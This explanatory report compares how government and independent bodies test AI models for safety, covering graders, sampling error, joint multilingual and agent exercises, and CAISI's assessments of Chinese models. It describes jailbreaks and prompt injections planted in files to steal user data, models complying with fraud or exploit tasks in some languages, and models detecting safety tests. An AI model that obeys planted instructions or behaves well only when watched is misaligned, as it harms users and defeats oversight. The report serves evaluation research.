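# Comparing AI safety evaluations between China, the United States and Europe

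## Why two institutes can test the same model and disagree

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or refuses to do. Testers give the model questions or tasks, score its output and report a number, often the share of tasks it solved or of harmful requests it refused. The British and American governments set up institutes for this work in late 2023. Other governments followed, and several Chinese organisations now run their own tests. People in many countries use the same models, so a test result from London can matter in Shanghai, and vice versa. Whether anyone in Shanghai can use that result depends first on whether it is comparable with others. Two results are comparable when a reader can attribute the difference between them to the models rather than the tests.

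The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 as an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and run an identical copy. At least two organisations then tested how readily it would help with a cyberattack. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the standards agency NIST, sent it 30 plainly malicious requests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of them, even when the testers added a public jailbreak, a prompt written to get round refusals. By contrast, the nonprofit SaferAI counted no refusals on its own offensive-cyber and dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported a general picture closer to SaferAI's, describing its evaluations of recent open-weight models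 as "largely unimpeded by safeguards".

The disagreement may not come from a mistake, because CAISI's own report contains both results. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 chat requests but none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it from ExploitBench, in which a model works step by step to turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser's V8 engine into a working attack. The chat requests stated a criminal purpose and the ExploitBench tasks did not, which was apparently enough to change whether the model refused.

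The biology results are harder to reconcile. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models it tested, though much more often than American ones. SaferAI saw no refusals. Differences in scoring may explain part of the gap. CAISI reports the share of answers that its graders marked "fully compliant", so a vague, partial answer lowers its figure without being a refusal. CAISI also keeps its biology questions private, so outsiders cannot check how closely they resemble SaferAI's.

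### Where two tests can part

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) breaks an evaluation into its elements: the exact system under test, the means of access, the settings and hardware, the questions, the prompts, the tools and budget, the grader, and the metric. These elements, along with language and chance, cover most of the reasons two honest testers can get different numbers.

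Two institutes can test different systems under the same model name. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 at 16-bit precision but seems to serve its own customers a compressed 8-bit version, so CAISI tested the 8-bit version. CAISI ran it on its own cloud servers and warns that tests through Z.ai's public interface could give different results, especially for security and safeguards. A company can add filters to a model it hosts, and a downloaded copy comes without them. For its capability tests of the American models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, CAISI used versions with the system-level safeguards switched off, which the public cannot get. A foreign tester with an ordinary account would meet more refusals and therefore record a lower capability.

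CAISI took one precaution worth copying. Before trusting its own installation, it reran two benchmarks for which Z.ai had published scores and checked that its results matched. This catches a broken set-up and also shows outside readers two benchmarks on which CAISI and Z.ai agree.

The wording of a prompt can change a model's score. On mathematics problems, CAISI used a prompt recommended by Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score, in that order. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on the same problems without it. Results can also depend on the language of the test. In UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, nine countries and the European Union agree that safeguards may work differently depending on where and how people use a system, and that this may call for multilingual tests.

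Scores also depend on the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and act in steps, and on the token budget, which limits how many tokens (word fragments) the model can read and write before the tester ends the run. CAISI notes, including in its published results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, tend to be lower than those of other evaluators. It attributes this to the system prompt, the scaffold and the token budget. CAISI's limit for that benchmark is 500,000 "weighted" tokens, which count output in full, new input at 23% and total input at 2%. A limit of 500,000 raw tokens would be much tighter.

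*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models with each of the four scaffolds that come with one test suite, keeping everything else the same. Changing the scaffold moved a single model's score by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one scaffold and came last under another. However, the paper acknowledges that with only 15 tasks per combination of model and scaffold, chance alone could produce a spread about that large. The results are therefore a reason to worry about scaffold effects but a poor basis for any correction factor.

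There is firmer evidence that the choice of grader affects results. A grader is the person, program or language model that scores the answers, and for safety questions it is usually a language model with written instructions. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) kept the grading model fixed, varied the wording of its instructions, and found swings of 24 percentage points, enough for models in the middle of the ranking to change places. Across twelve grader configurations, the average agreement was 0.47 on Cohen's kappa, a measure on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The paper had no human labels to show which wording was right, so it calls the benchmarks under-specified rather than inaccurate, but under-specification is enough to make two institutes' results hard to compare. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found higher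 agreement when a second model regraded 198 answers from its tests and matched the original grade on 179 of them (kappa 0.79), but only one of its four benchmarks needed a language model as grader.

Disagreement on this scale is common. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 published results on 5,816 models. Where more than one organisation had reported the same measurement, the scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Such comparisons were rarely possible, because only one organisation had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. In addition, 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test, such as the prompt or the temperature (which controls how random the model's output is).

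### Chance, and what a bigger sample cannot repair

Chance is the one source of disagreement with a simple formula. If a model passes a share *p* of *n* independent questions, the standard error of that pass rate is

√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* ).

If a model scores 80% on 300 questions, the standard error is about 2.3 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about ±4.5 points. If two institutes each draw their own 300 questions from the same pool, the margin on the difference between their scores is wider by a factor of √2, or about ±6.4 points. Scores of 83 and 78 differ by less than that, so they are consistent with each other. If both institutes use the same questions, the variation from question sampling largely cancels, leaving the model's own variation from run to run.

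Safety tests often have far fewer than 300 questions. With 30 requests, the size of CAISI's cyber set, the margin of error at *p* = 0.8 is about ±14 points. With ten tasks and no refusals, the formula wrongly gives an error of zero. A model that refused 26% of such tasks in the long run would still get through ten without a refusal about one time in twenty.

Published error margins can mean different things. CAISI gives GLM-5.2 a score of 75.3 ± 2.0 on the 489 tasks of SWE-Bench Verified. The formula reproduces that 2.0 as one standard error, so the 95% margin is nearly twice as wide. The error bars in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) are already 95% intervals. The scores can differ too. CAISI's report of 8 July gives GLM-5.2 21.4 ± 0.9 on ExploitBench, while the joint assessment, published two weeks later, gives it 24 on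 the same benchmark and doesn't explain the change. If the second figure has a similar error, the gap is about two standard errors, which is roughly where chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A small change in the set-up would explain the gap just as well.

More questions help only with chance. Write an institute's score as θ + *b* + *e*, where θ is what the model would score under some agreed reference set-up, *b* is the shift that comes from this institute's own choices, and *e* is sampling error. When two institutes test the same model, θ drops out and the difference between their scores is

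(*b*₁ − *b*₂) + (*e*₁ − *e*₂).

As *n* grows, the second bracket shrinks towards zero and the first does not change. Suppose one institute's prompt lowers a model's score by 5 points. If each institute asks 300 questions, the noise is ±6.4 points, which can hide that difference. If each asks 30,000, the noise falls to about ±0.6 points and the difference stands out. A larger sample can therefore make a difference between tests look more like a difference between models. The solution is to agree on a reference set-up. National measurement institutes have done this with their agreed reference values, but AI evaluators have not.

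### Construct, elicitation and validity

Some disagreements would remain even if both institutes used identical settings, because their tests measure different constructs (the capability or tendency that a test is meant to measure). The GLM-5.2 results suggest that "cyber safeguards" covers at least two constructs, which are whether a model refuses an openly criminal request and whether it refuses attack work that nobody has labelled as criminal. A model can score high on one and zero on the other. Because of translation, two institutes can also agree to exchange "safety" results while having different subjects in mind. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) points out that the Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both "safety" and "security". Chinese policy thinking about AI security also has its own history, which is older than the international discussion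 of AI safety.

Elicitation is the prompting, tools and tuning that testers use to bring out what a model can do. Institutes may deliberately put different amounts of effort into it. The guidance that UK AISI published for its partner institutes allows for two aims, measuring the model's best performance and measuring its performance under expected real use, and each calls for different effort. Effort matters more for a finding that a model cannot do something than for a finding that it can. In the joint UK–US test, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. That one success shows that the model can do it. But at a success rate of one in ten, a tester who stopped after five attempts would have seen no success 59% of the time and might have reported that the capability was absent. Institutes should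 therefore find it easier to accept each other's findings that a model has a capability than findings that it lacks one.

Validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion that someone draws from it. A test can give the same score in every laboratory and still lack validity. The most difficult threat to validity at present is that models can detect when they are being tested. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the main developments of the previous year and warns that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* describes similar findings about Chinese models by the group Neo Research. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a benchmark, institutes in Beijing and London may get the same score and both be wrong about how it behaves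 in use, because agreement between testers doesn't rule out errors they share.

### Who does the testing, and with what powers

Few of these bodies can compel anyone to do anything. CAISI, the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, works with developers by voluntary agreement. In late June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to put the office into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), which implies that it had no statute of its own at the time. The administration favours this voluntary approach. The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them when he presented an executive order and an industry accord in September, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The White House had finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier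 models in August but had not released the text by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

By November 2026 the office had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), another change, and its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press story in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The version in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that the center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. The end of publication is probably the worst of these changes for comparison between countries, because foreign institutes can't use reports they don't see, whereas they can allow for bias in a published one.

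UK AISI has tested frontier models since November 2023, in areas that its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes as critical to national security and public safety. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no statutory power to demand a model, so it too depends on the companies' consent. Singapore's AI Safety Institute, at Nanyang Technological University, is a research body without regulatory powers. The European Union is the exception, because its AI Act allows the European Commission, through its AI Office, to demand documents about a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, restrict or withdraw it from the market and fine the provider. Under the Act's timetable, these powers took effect in August 2026.

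The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) has a name like those of the institutes elsewhere, but it does no testing itself. Launched in February 2025, it exists mainly to represent China in international talks, according to *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which draws on interviews and Chinese-language documents. It is a coalition of eight existing institutions, some of which do test models, and its exact relation to the government is unclear. One member, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), is a think tank inside the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Its Fangsheng platform checks model outputs for gender bias, violent content and "public order and morality", according to IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*. Another member, Shanghai AI Lab, is a government-backed research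 institute that runs the widely used OpenCompass test platform. It also publishes its own assessments of frontier risks, most recently *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

Concordia AI, an independent organisation, tracks cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from 15 Chinese and foreign developers. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* describes the organisation's platform as the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks. A second version followed in July 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. The Cyberspace Administration of China, not any of these four organisations, has the power to keep a model off the Chinese market. It requires a security assessment and a filing before a company offers a generative AI service to the public.

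The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UK coordinates it in 2026. China is not a member, though individual Chinese experts attended some of the founding meetings in San Francisco in November 2024. DigiChina could not establish whether the organisers had excluded China or China had no institute to send. Members do not have to accept each other's results. So far they have run joint tests and agreed on general principles, such as reporting uncertainty and giving enough detail for others to repeat the work, but they have not settled how much information evaluators should share.

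### What one country could accept from another

Under a mutual recognition agreement, each party accepts specified results, certificates or testing bodies of the other. People who call for such agreements in AI do not always say what they want recognised, and some options require much more trust than others.

Accepting another country's test methods requires the least trust. A government can read the procedure and run the test in its own laboratory with its own staff, where it will find out if the procedure is bad. This already happens without any treaty. CAISI runs its agent tests on Inspect, software from UK AISI, and Concordia AI's platform in China uses American benchmarks such as Cybench.

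Accepting another country's test data, meaning the results and records from its tests, takes more trust, because the receiving government has to believe that the foreign testers followed the procedure as described and didn't omit inconvenient runs. It can still draw its own conclusions from the data. It can also rerun a sample of the tests if the model is open-weight, but often can't if the model is closed, because the developer controls access.

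A certificate gives a testing body's verdict without the underlying data. Anyone who accepts certificates from a foreign body therefore has to trust its competence and independence, including for future tests under a new director. Someone also has to supervise the body, and both sides have to trust the supervisor. The American office's recent history illustrates how quickly the grounds for such trust can change.

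A country gives up the most when it agrees to be bound by another government's decision that a model may be released, because it can no longer decide for itself how much risk is worth taking, for what benefit and on whose behalf. Two governments can agree on every measurement and still decide this differently.

The most obvious saving would come from repeating fewer tests. An agentic cyber test is expensive because ten attempts at the simulated network attack, at up to 100 million tokens each, can use a billion tokens on one model. But figures from Reuel and colleagues suggest that repetition is not much of a problem today, because nearly every pairing of model and benchmark has results from only one party. The saving would grow if more governments made tests compulsory.

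If Shanghai AI Lab finds that an American model can help an amateur make a pathogen, or CAISI finds the same of a Chinese model, the warning is useful to the other side only if the other side believes it. A government that has never examined its rival's methods has good reason to suspect a trade manoeuvre. Likewise, a promise not to release models above some level of capability means little unless both parties would measure the same level in the same model.

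One worry about recognition, however, is that it would mean accepting bad results, some of them simply weak. Singer and colleagues note that the quality and nature of the Chinese evaluations are sometimes unclear. On the American side, CAISI is modest about the field as a whole. It wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026 that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

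Other results would reflect political priorities. Some Chinese evaluations look for outputs that the government considers harmful to the national image. CAISI gave the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking a "CCP alignment score", referring to the Chinese Communist Party, and NIST's announcement of CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation included a promise to "ensure continued U.S. leadership in AI". A government may have good domestic reasons to measure such things, and a political test does not invalidate the cyber scores in the same suite. But when both are combined into an overall safety score, a foreign reader can no longer separate them. Accepting results test by test avoids this problem but requires a longer negotiation over which tests to accept.

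## Three joint tests by allied institutes

Government institutes have come closest to a shared reference set-up in three joint tests within the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The members founded the network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it in December 2025, after running all three tests. They are on good terms and share software, so the tests give an idea of how hard comparison is when politics does not interfere.

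In most of this work, one institute ran the models while the others translated questions and graded answers. The exercises therefore produced much evidence about translation and grading, but very little about whether two institutes would get the same score for the same model.

### The pilot of November 2024

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the pilot. They tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on three benchmarks, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), which examines how the work was divided in all three joint tests. Other members contributed "input", but the pilot report names only the three lead institutes.

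The pilot tested only one model, so it could not compare models. The American institute ran a general-knowledge test in 14 languages, and the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The model may know those languages less well, or the translated questions may have been worse. It is not possible to tell which from one model and one set of translations.

### The multilingual test of February 2025

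Singapore and Japan led a multilingual safety test, and the UK led a separate cybersecurity test. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) lists the other participants as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea. It also names five organisations whose researchers did part of Australia's share of the work, so an "Australian" result can come from several laboratories. Adan and colleagues say the US gave some input on the cybersecurity analysis, though they rate the evidence for this as low.

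*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the multilingual test, which began with 699 prompts. Of these, 400 came from the industry consortium MLCommons and covered privacy, intellectual property, and violent and non-violent crime. Another 48 were privacy questions from a Japanese dataset. The other 251, from Meta, were prompt injections, which are designed to make a model break its instructions, for example by revealing a password. Members translated all or part of the 699 prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, producing more than 6,000 new prompts.

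Singapore then ran two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on its own test software. A third language model graded whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. Human annotators graded the same answers, and the human grade was used wherever it differed from the model's.

One model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. Both faced the same prompts on the same platform, and humans graded both, so most of that gap comes from differences between the models. The report does not reveal which model is which. It also lists both as having 20 to 30 billion parameters, which fits Gemma 2 but not Mistral Large, whose open-weight versions had 123 billion at the time. An outsider trying to repeat the test could not be sure which models to download.

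The gaps between languages have more than one cause. Every language came within about 10–15% of English overall, but prompt injections often worked better outside English. In Japan's results, 63.7% of them succeeded against one model in Japanese, compared with 26.3% in English. With 251 prompts, chance can't explain a gap that wide. For the other model, the figures were 33% and 23%. Vij and colleagues report that when the English and non-English verdicts on a prompt differed, over 80% of the differences arose because the model had given a different answer, rather than because the annotators had different standards. Those different answers could come from the models themselves or from translations that changed the question.

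Translation clearly affected the results in Malay. One English prompt asked the model to "forge" some handwriting, but the Malay version used *menyalin* ("copy"), a more innocent request, which affected the answer. Another prompt asked the model to translate the English word "Hello" into Spanish, but the Malay version also changed "Hello" to "Helo". The model refused because "Helo" is not an English word, so counting refusals would have wrongly recorded this as a safeguard working.

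A faithfully translated prompt can also fail as a test under another country's law. The Cantonese annotator judged answers by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where T. S. Eliot's copyright expired at the start of 2016. A prompt meant to make the model infringe the copyright of *The Waste Land* therefore no longer asked for anything illegal.

Models sometimes appeared safe because their language skills were poor. In a French test, testers told the model not to discuss space travel, then asked it to decode a scrambled question about the first crewed Moon landing. The model mistakenly decoded it as a question about the largest country in the world, and so appeared to have followed the instruction. Some Telugu answers were so garbled that annotators could mark them as harmless. One model answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English.

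The automatic grader's ratings differed from human ratings on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. Its most common error was accepting answers that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information. France found a more obvious error, in which the grader marked the password "Delta012" as kept secret even though the model had replied that it couldn't reveal the password but could say that it was not "Delta012".

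Errors like these can distort comparisons between models. On 400 Japanese prompts, human annotators rejected 81 answers from one model and 30 from the other, while the automatic grader rejected only 41 and 11. The gap between the models' scores was therefore about 13 points by the human count (about 80% and 92.5%) but 7.5 points by the grader's (about 90% and 97%).

### The agent test of July 2025

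Nine members took part in the next exercise, which tested agents (models that use tools and act in several steps). The US did not take part, although the testers used a version of the Cybench hacking benchmark that CAISI had prepared. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on two strands, one on fraud and leaks of private information and one on cybersecurity.

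Singapore led the fraud and leakage strand, which had 156 tasks in each of nine languages and gave the agents simulated tools. In 93 tasks, the user asked for something plainly harmful, such as a fake identity. In 38, the request was harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained planted instructions to send away the user's data or money. In the remaining 25, the request was harmless but easy to carry out unsafely, for example posting a batch of tweets when one contained a password. A large closed model (A) and a smaller open-weight one (B) acted as the agents, and two other models graded them.

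Model A passed 46% of tasks on average and Model B 23%, and A did better in every language. This shows a difference between the models, but the pass rate mixes safety with competence. An agent could fail a harmless task because it couldn't work the tools, and about 30% of the harmless tasks in English ended in such execution failures. Incompetence could also help an agent pass, since agents sometimes mistook a planted instruction for ordinary text and ignored it. Canada's team found that both models did better in Farsi than in English when the user was harmless. The team suspected that the models were worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

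Translation caused more trouble than before, because the testers had to translate parts of the tools' code as well as the prompts. Some of the Hindi and Telugu tools looked people up by exact name. The translators had put the names into the local script, but some agents turned them back into English, found no match and failed. In the leakage tasks, Model A's technical failures rose from 1.3% in English to about 14% in Telugu.

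One Telugu result does look like a real safeguard failure. The agent's task was to pose as customer service for Safaricom, a Kenyan phone company, and send a customer a fake link for changing a payment PIN. Both models refused in English but complied in Telugu.

The table below shows how often the automatic graders disagreed with humans. The February figures come from Vij and colleagues and the July figures from the language chapters in Seah and colleagues. Where a July cell has two figures, they are for fraud and leakage tasks. A dash means the exercise did not include the language or, for Japanese in July, that Japan's chapter gives pass rates instead.

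| Language | February 2025 (%) | July 2025, larger grader (%) | July 2025, smaller grader (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 or less | 12 / 20 | 16 / 34 |
| French | 8.3 | 10 / 20 | 14 / 34 |
| Korean | 6.7 | 9 / 25 | 16 / 28 |
| Farsi | 8.9 | 22 overall | 27 overall |
| Hindi | – | 27 / 25 | 44 / 52 |
| Kiswahili | 5 or less | 30 / 45 | 38 / 45 |
| Telugu | 15.0 | 35–40 overall | 35–40 overall |
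| Mandarin | 10.6 | 34 / 52 | 45 / 65 |
| Japanese | 18.9 | – | – |
| Cantonese, Malay | 5 or less | – | – |

These figures are less precise than they appear. The February figures seem to combine disagreements about acceptability with disagreements about refusal. The table lists 8.3% for French, but France's chapter reports 97% agreement on acceptability. The July summary gives narrower overall ranges, 15–36% for the larger grader and 23–41% for the smaller, probably because it excludes transcripts that human annotators could not classify.

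Disagreement still rose sharply between the exercises, most of all in Kiswahili. This may be mostly because agent transcripts are long and hard to judge, and the graders were different. But in February the human annotators could also see the automatic grader's verdicts while they worked, whereas in July Singapore kept those verdicts out of the annotation sheet. Some of the earlier agreement may have come from annotators following the automatic grader.

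Japan's chapter has the most worrying example. On the 25 harmless-but-risky tasks in English, human annotators passed Model A on 68% and Model B on 28%. The automatic grader also passed A on 68% but passed B on 72%, reversing which model looked safer.

### Settings, tokens and faults in the cyber strand

UK AISI led the cyber strand and ran the tests with the EU AI Office and Australia. They tested two open-weight models, E and F, on 40 professional-level hacking puzzles from Cybench and 79 easier ones from Intercode. Each model had ten attempts per puzzle and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The testers then changed one setting at a time.

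Most changes to the settings had little effect, and the choice of benchmark mattered far more than any of them. Model E succeeded in about 68% of attempts on Intercode and 11% on Cybench, and Model F in 57% and 8%. Changing the prompt or removing a tool had no significant effect. A higher temperature lowered E's scores but hardly affected F's. The report's closing summary mistakenly swaps the two models when it describes this temperature effect.

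Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million barely improved results. Model E hit the limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but it was mostly repeating itself, and extra tokens did not help. Seah and colleagues warn that stronger models may behave differently. The later UK–US test of Kimi K3 allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, so 2.5 million is not a suitable general standard.

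Errors in the tests caused some failures. The instructions for one Intercode puzzle gave the name of the file to open as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed because of this. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. The puzzles could still be solved in other ways, but part of Model F's lower score may be due to faulty tasks that it stopped attempting.

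The repeated attempts also showed how much the result of a single run can depend on luck. On about half of the Intercode puzzles, a model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. The results of the fraud and leakage strand come from only one run of each task.

### Who designed the tests and who ran them

Adan and colleagues made one record for each institute in each exercise, which gave 29 rather than 30 because the US missed the last exercise. They noted who designed the test, who ran models and who got credit for the work. Seven records list no role because the pilot report doesn't say what those institutes did. Of the remaining 22, only 13 show an institute running a model.

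Singapore and the UK led part of every exercise and ran models each time. Japan and the US each did so once. Australia ran models in two exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU AI Office each ran them in one. Canada and Kenya have no recorded model runs, although Kenya's role grew. In February 2025 its staff annotated and analysed Kiswahili answers, and by July they had written ten new fraud tasks and the tools for them. Singapore ran those tasks and set the scoring. Four institutes that did not lead the July exercise had a substantial part in its design, and Kenya was the only one of them that did not run any models.

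Academic credit was more evenly spread, as Kenyan and Canadian staff co-authored both later reports. However, no government agreed to accept another's test result in place of its own.

The study relies on published documents, so "none recorded" does not prove that an institute ran nothing, and it can't show whether an institute wanted a larger role. Canada is rich and ended up in much the same position as Kenya, so money alone does not explain the pattern. Adan and colleagues also point out that automatic grading was least reliable for the languages of participants with the least control over the tests. That link looks weak, because grading disagreement was worst for Japanese in February, when Japan was a co-leader, and Singapore itself handled Hindi in July.

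The members have equal seats but are not equally able to check each other. An institute that has only graded transcripts from Singapore's platform can say whether it agrees with the grades, but not whether the platform served the model properly or whether another set-up would have produced different transcripts.

Institutes can be compared only if at least two of them do the same work separately, which happened three times after the pilot. In February 2025 Japan and Australia reran the Japanese and Mandarin tests on slightly different computing set-ups to see whether the differences affected the results, but the report's findings don't include a figure for the effect. In July three institutes ran the cyber tests from a common baseline, but the published scores for each model are pooled across institutes.

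The July exercise also contains a small comparison of human graders. Australia and Japan both checked the English transcripts from the fraud and leakage strand and published pass rates by model and type of task. Japan warns that its model letters may not match the main report's, but the two countries' figures are so close that the letters almost certainly do match. Nine of the ten pass rates differ by at most one task. The tenth, for Model B on the harmless-but-risky tasks, is 12% (3 of 25) in Australia's chapter and 28% (7 of 25) in Japan's. Australia attributes the low score mainly to tool failures, so the two teams may have classified broken runs differently. It is encouraging that the two institutes mostly arrived at the same pass rates from the same transcripts, although matching totals can hide disagreements on individual tasks.

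In the three exercises, the institutes mainly developed methods together. Seah and colleagues state that test results were not their primary focus. National measurement institutes publish how far each laboratory's result lies from an agreed value, but the three exercises included no such comparison. Adan and colleagues found no later joint exercise published by October 2026.

### What the members have agreed in writing

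In February 2026 UK AISI published the Network's points of agreement and its open questions. The members agreed on reporting uncertainty, using repeatable methods and the possible need for multilingual tests, and the joint exercises had given them good reasons to do so. They left open how much evaluators should disclose. This matters in practice because the July 2025 report withholds the names of the models it tested, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests.

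In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published more detailed advice in *Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests. It builds on guidance from NIST. Its central distinction is between generating a model's answers and scoring them. Evaluators should always score answers with the same criteria, instructions and graders. Prompts and settings may differ between models if the aim is to find each model's best performance, because a prompt that suits one model can make another perform worse.

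The rule gives sensible results for GLM-5.2, whose mathematics scores fell without Z.ai's recommended prompt. An evaluator might compare it with a model that does equally well under any prompt. To find out which works better for ordinary users, who have never heard of Z.ai's prompt, the evaluator should give both models the same plain wording, and GLM-5.2 deserves its lower score. To find out which is capable of more, the evaluator should give each model the prompt that suits it best. The same answer key applies to both models in either case.

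The rule is less helpful when two institutes test the same model. For example, the London institute might spend a week improving its prompt and report 70%, while the Singapore institute spends a day and reports 62%. Both would have followed the rule, but the eight-point gap might only reflect how much work each put into its prompt. The higher figure is probably the better estimate of what the model can do, provided that the model did not cheat and the London institute did not tune its prompt on the final questions. To find out whether the prompts explain the gap, each institute would also have to run the other's prompt, a step the guide does not include.

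The rule on scoring also needs a qualification, because the same grader may not be equally accurate everywhere. In July 2025 the same grader, with its instructions translated, disagreed with humans on 12% of the English fraud tasks and 34% of the Mandarin ones. *Best Practice* tells evaluators to check automatic graders against human judgements on a representative sample. Judging by the joint tests, that sample should include every language and every model, because the errors varied with both.

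The guide also warns evaluators not to tune their prompts on the questions they will use for the final score. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70–80% of a benchmark for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final score. On a benchmark of 100 questions, that leaves about 25, and a score of 80% on 25 questions has a 95% margin of about ±16 points. Two institutes that split the benchmark differently would also report scores on different questions, so they would need to agree beforehand on the split and, preferably, on a larger benchmark.

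The guide covers only automated tests of what models can do. It excludes agents, safeguards (even automated refusal tests), propensities (how likely a model is to behave in a certain way), assessments by subject experts, and studies of how much a model helps people with a task. It notes that many of its practices also suit agents and points to other guides for the rest, but its formal scope still excludes the main subjects of the Network's 2025 exercises, which were refusals in ten languages and the behaviour of agents. It also excludes the interpretation of results, so two institutes could follow every step, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model is dangerous.

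## US government tests of Chinese models

CAISI published at least six assessments of Chinese models between September 2025 and September 2026. Chinese developers usually publish their own scores, so readers can compare most of CAISI's results with the developer's. The results differ for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Hangzhou company DeepSeek. DeepSeek's own tests put the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, American models that were then about two months old. CAISI (2026), in its *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* of 1 May, put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

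### Two months or eight

Most of the difference seems to come from the choice of benchmarks. CAISI's own scores (in per cent) are enough to show this.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99 | 94 | 96 |
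| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad and research science | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software repairs | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 71 | 46 | 32 |

On the first six benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 does about as well as Opus 4.6, which roughly matches DeepSeek's own assessment. It is ahead on four, one point behind on GPQA-Diamond and five points behind on SWE-Bench Verified. On the last three, which DeepSeek's technical report does not include, it is 14 to 17 points behind.

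This doesn't make DeepSeek's selection dishonest, since the company could not have run PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks beforehand rather than choosing them based on results, but a list fixed in advance can still favour one side. CAISI gives each of its five domains equal weight in the overall result, so in this evaluation one set of hacking puzzles counts as much as three mathematics competitions together. That is reasonable for a government worried about cyberattacks, but another institute could in good faith choose different weights and find a lag longer or shorter than eight months.

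PortBench and the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2 are held-out benchmarks, whose owners keep the questions private so that developers cannot train on them. If DeepSeek V4 had been trained on answers to the public tests, it would do worse on held-out ones. It would also do worse if it were weaker at these kinds of task, and rewriting a program in another language, as PortBench requires, is a different task from repairing one. DeepSeek V4 also trails on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public, although its 32% score is partly an estimate because CAISI ran only some of the 285 challenges and used a statistical model to infer the results for the rest. The mathematics tests are too easy to separate the models. To distinguish leaked answers from weaker skill, CAISI would need fresh questions of the same kind and difficulty as those in a public benchmark, and its report does not include any.

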